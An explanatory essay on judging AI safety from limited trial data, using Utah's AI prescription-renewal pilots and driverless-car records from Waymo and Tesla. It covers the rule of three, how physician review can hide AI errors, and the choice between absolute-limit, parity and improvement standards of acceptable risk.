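About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its AI and its physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at most. But the doctor who first prescribed a drug, who would be well placed to notice a bad renewal, may not know that Doctronic has renewed it. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the company updates the Surescripts record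 but doesn't alert that doctor.

In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), who had learned of the pilot only after it was live, asked the state to suspend it immediately. They argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, because someone has to check for side effects and new drug interactions and ask whether the treatment still works. A patient who keeps renewing without that assessment could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. The American College of Physicians also objected to renewals that no physician reviews at the time.

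The state refused to suspend the pilot, on the grounds that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. It did make changes, including removing at least one drug from the list. The physician's review addresses the worry about patients in the first phase, but not about what follows. In October 2026, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported that a physician still had to approve every renewal, so after nine months the pilot had not left its first phase.

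### What a clean record proves

Suppose that no serious harm occurs in n independent cases. If the true rate of harm is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If no serious harm occurs in a set of cases, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about three divided by the number of cases. This is often called the rule of three. After 250 cases without serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, and after 1,000 it could be as high as 0.3%. At a rate of 0.3%, an AI handling 100,000 renewals a year would cause 300 serious harms annually. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, Utah would need about 30,000 cases without serious harm.

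The cases also have to be independent. One patient who renews four drugs doesn't provide as much evidence as four patients, because the same mistake about that patient's kidneys could affect all four renewals.

Nolla's rule about hard stops has the same problem, though it looks strict. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that Nolla's first phase covers 100 patients. If ten of them have a condition that rules out the drug, only those ten test whether the app detects such conditions. An app that misses a quarter of such patients would still have about a 6% chance of identifying all ten. A small trial is less of a concern for Nolla than for Doctronic, because the usual side effects of acne creams are redness and peeling.

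Sampling in the third phase is a weak way to find rare errors. If the AI issues ten harmful renewals in a month, a random 5% sample has a 40% chance of including at least one of them, and a 10% sample has a 65% chance. The reviewer must then recognise that the renewal is harmful, and the patient may already have taken the medicine. Physicians could find more errors with the same effort by sampling riskier drugs more heavily. A newer refill pilot in Utah, with the company August AI, ranks drugs by risk, but it uses the ranking to decide which drugs to include in the pilot, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026).

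### Why a supervised trial can mislead

In the first phase of Utah's trial, a physician can stop a bad renewal before it reaches the patient, so a lack of harm is evidence about the AI and the physician together. The state needs to know how many harmful renewals the AI would have issued alone, and the trial's records could understate that number.

A reviewer may correct an error without recording it. For example, a physician might phone a patient, learn that she is pregnant and arrange a different medicine, then record only that the case is closed. The trial then loses its most valuable evidence, even though the physician treated the patient correctly.

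A reviewer may also agree with a wrong recommendation. If reviewers recognise a share d of the harmful recommendations, finding none in n cases gives an upper bound of 3 ÷ (n × d) on the rate of harmful recommendations, instead of 3 ÷ n. The physicians who checked AI-drafted messages caught only a third of the flawed ones. If Utah's reviewers did no better, finding nothing harmful in 250 cases would be compatible with a rate of 3.6%, three times the bound from the simple rule.

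Even careful reviewers can't account for information they don't have. Utah's physicians decided whether renewal was appropriate based on the information the AI had gathered. In a memorandum on the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) lists facts that a full medical record might contain but a dispensing record doesn't, such as recent blood tests or a new diagnosis of kidney disease. If the patient doesn't mention the diagnosis, the AI and the physician will both miss it, and this will count as an agreement in the trial.

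The office recommended encouraging patients to share their records or have a free telehealth appointment, while letting them refuse both. This keeps the service open to people without a regular doctor and should improve many decisions. But the AI may have the least information about the patients who refuse.

A more informative trial would have some physicians decide from the full record before they see the AI's recommendation. The organisers would log every correction, plant some cases in which renewal would be dangerous, and contact patients weeks later to ask about side effects and hospital visits. Doing this for every case would be expensive, but a random sample of cases from the first phase would be enough to estimate d.

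### Updates and new users

Evidence about one version of a system may not apply to the next. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because physicians found many escalations too cautious. Out of 1,000 requests, the current version escalates 280. Physicians would consider about 87 of those unnecessary and 193 justified. A version that approves the 87 might also approve some of the 193, and there is no way to tell how many from the old version's record.

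Doctronic also hopes to add drugs to its list, including some injectables it left off for safety. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, warns of "scope creep", in which a company changes a tool after approval and the changes get less scrutiny than the original version did.

The users of an AI service also change over time. People who try it in its first months may be healthier than later users, or better at describing their symptoms. The state's AI office acknowledges that it doesn't know how the pilot's users differ from other patients. A clean record among confident users who take one common drug is weak evidence of how the service will perform for an 80-year-old who takes nine.

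Restarting the count after every update would be the strictest response, but a company that updates its software monthly might never reach 1,000 patients. A less demanding method is to run the old and new versions on the same saved cases and have physicians examine every case where the two disagree, which focuses the review on what the update changed. This method can't show how the new version would question a patient, because the saved answers are responses to the old version's questions, so a large change should still send the system back to an earlier phase.

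### How many miles a driverless car needs

*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applies the rule of three to cars. Americans suffered about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no deadlier, a company would need them to drive 3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million miles, or about 275 million miles, without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph. If one death occurred along the way, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

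The software would change many times in those years, so the company would be testing a series of different automated drivers. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale.

Waymo has gathered evidence of safety faster by counting injuries as well as deaths. In a study published in 2025, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo examined 56.7 million miles driven with nobody at the wheel. They estimated human crash rates from police reports in the same areas, counting only the kinds of road that Waymo used. They then adjusted for where its cars drove most and for unreported minor crashes. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes causing a suspected serious injury or a death than the estimate for human drivers. In the company's figures to June 2025, which cover 96 million miles, the reduction was 91%.

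Critics point out that Waymo's own staff did the analysis and that the results depend on how they built the human comparison. The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars, so it is easier to beat than a sober driver in a new car. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re partly addresses this criticism. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models with modern safety features.

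The record is less informative about deaths. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about one death in 96 million miles, so even a record with no deaths over that distance would prove little. Philip Koopman has made this point repeatedly. Crash rates also leave out harm that involves no collision, such as when a stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance in San Francisco. Remote workers help the cars in uncertain situations, so the record supports removing the driver but not the remote workers.

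Even with these reservations, the evidence for fewer injuries is strong. It comes from cars with no one at the wheel, so no driver could have prevented the software's crashes.

### A car with no steering wheel

Tesla's Cybercab has much less public evidence behind it. Tesla began commercial service with a small number of them in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. The cars have no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, so a passenger who sees danger has no ordinary way to steer or brake.

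Federal regulators opened an inquiry the same day. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), it covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and concerns how Tesla certified their compliance with federal safety standards. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars. Many of the standards assume a human driver, and the agency wants to know how much Tesla's certification relied on its judgment that some of them don't apply to a car without controls. Opening an inquiry doesn't mean the agency has found a violation.

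Even if the certification proves sound, it would be little evidence of how well the Cybercab drives. The federal standards mostly cover equipment and crash protection, such as brakes and airbags, and don't include a driving test for software, so a car could meet all of them and still run red lights.

Tesla has data from billions of miles that customers have driven with its supervised system, but drivers were there to correct the software. To estimate how the car would do alone, Tesla would have to work out which interventions prevented a crash, which were unnecessary, and when a driver should have intervened but only luck prevented a crash. Driving without anyone ready to take over avoids this problem, provided that the company starts with few cars on easy roads and publishes the results before it expands. Tesla told the agency that it plans to expand gradually, but this counts as staged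 removal only if poor results at one stage can stop the next.

### Three standards of acceptable risk

People disagree about what standard a tool should have to meet, so even perfect data wouldn't settle whether it is safe enough. One standard is an absolute limit on the rate of serious harm, whatever the alternative to the tool is. Another is parity, which requires the tool to do at least as well as a competent human. A third is improvement, which requires only that the tool do better than what people have now where it is used.

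In the debate over Utah's pilots, physicians mostly argue for parity. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that AI prescribers should have to meet rigorous standards like those for doctors. The state's AI office leans towards improvement. It points out in its memorandum that busy clinicians already approve renewals from a queue without looking closely at each patient, and that pharmacists in most states can issue emergency refills from dispensing records alone. By some estimates, a fifth of Utah's adults have no primary care provider.

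The same tool can meet one of the three standards and fail another. Suppose an AI refill service leads to 15 serious harms a year for every 10,000 patients, while care from a careful doctor with enough time would lead to 5. Current care leads to 40 in a remote district, where many people run out of medicine while waiting for an appointment, and to 8 in a city with plenty of clinics. The regulator has set an absolute limit of 20.

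| Standard | Harms per 10,000 patients must be | Remote district | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute limit | At most 20 | Pass | Pass |
| Parity with a competent doctor | At most 5 | Fail | Fail |
| Improvement on present care | Below 40 in the district, below 8 in the city | Pass | Fail |

Under the parity standard, the district would reject a service that prevents 25 serious harms a year for every 10,000 patients. Under the absolute limit, the city would accept a service that adds seven such harms. The improvement standard gives the more sensible answer in both places, at least if the service replaces present care and isn't just used by people who could easily have seen a doctor.

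Improvement is also the easiest standard to abuse, because whoever chooses the comparison can make the alternative look bad. In its memorandum, the state's AI office acknowledges this weakness in its own argument, conceding that an emergency doctor can examine the patient and a local pharmacist may know them, while the AI can do neither. The office adds that a patient's past records matter most in chronic disease, which the pilot covers.

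The standard can also entrench poor care. If the district later gets two good clinics and harm falls to 8, the AI service no longer passes, but the health authority may have come to depend on it. Regulators would have to repeat the comparison every few years. A separate limit makes sense for people who never chose the tool. Without one, a driverless taxi could reduce average harm by protecting passengers while putting pedestrians in more danger.

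These verdicts assume that the true rates are known, but a trial can only estimate them. Even the absolute limit of 20 harms per 10,000 patients would be hard to test. If the true rate were 15, a trial would need about 20,000 patients to have just an even chance of showing with 95% confidence that the service is under the limit. That is 16 times as many patients as in the first two phases of Utah's pilot combined.
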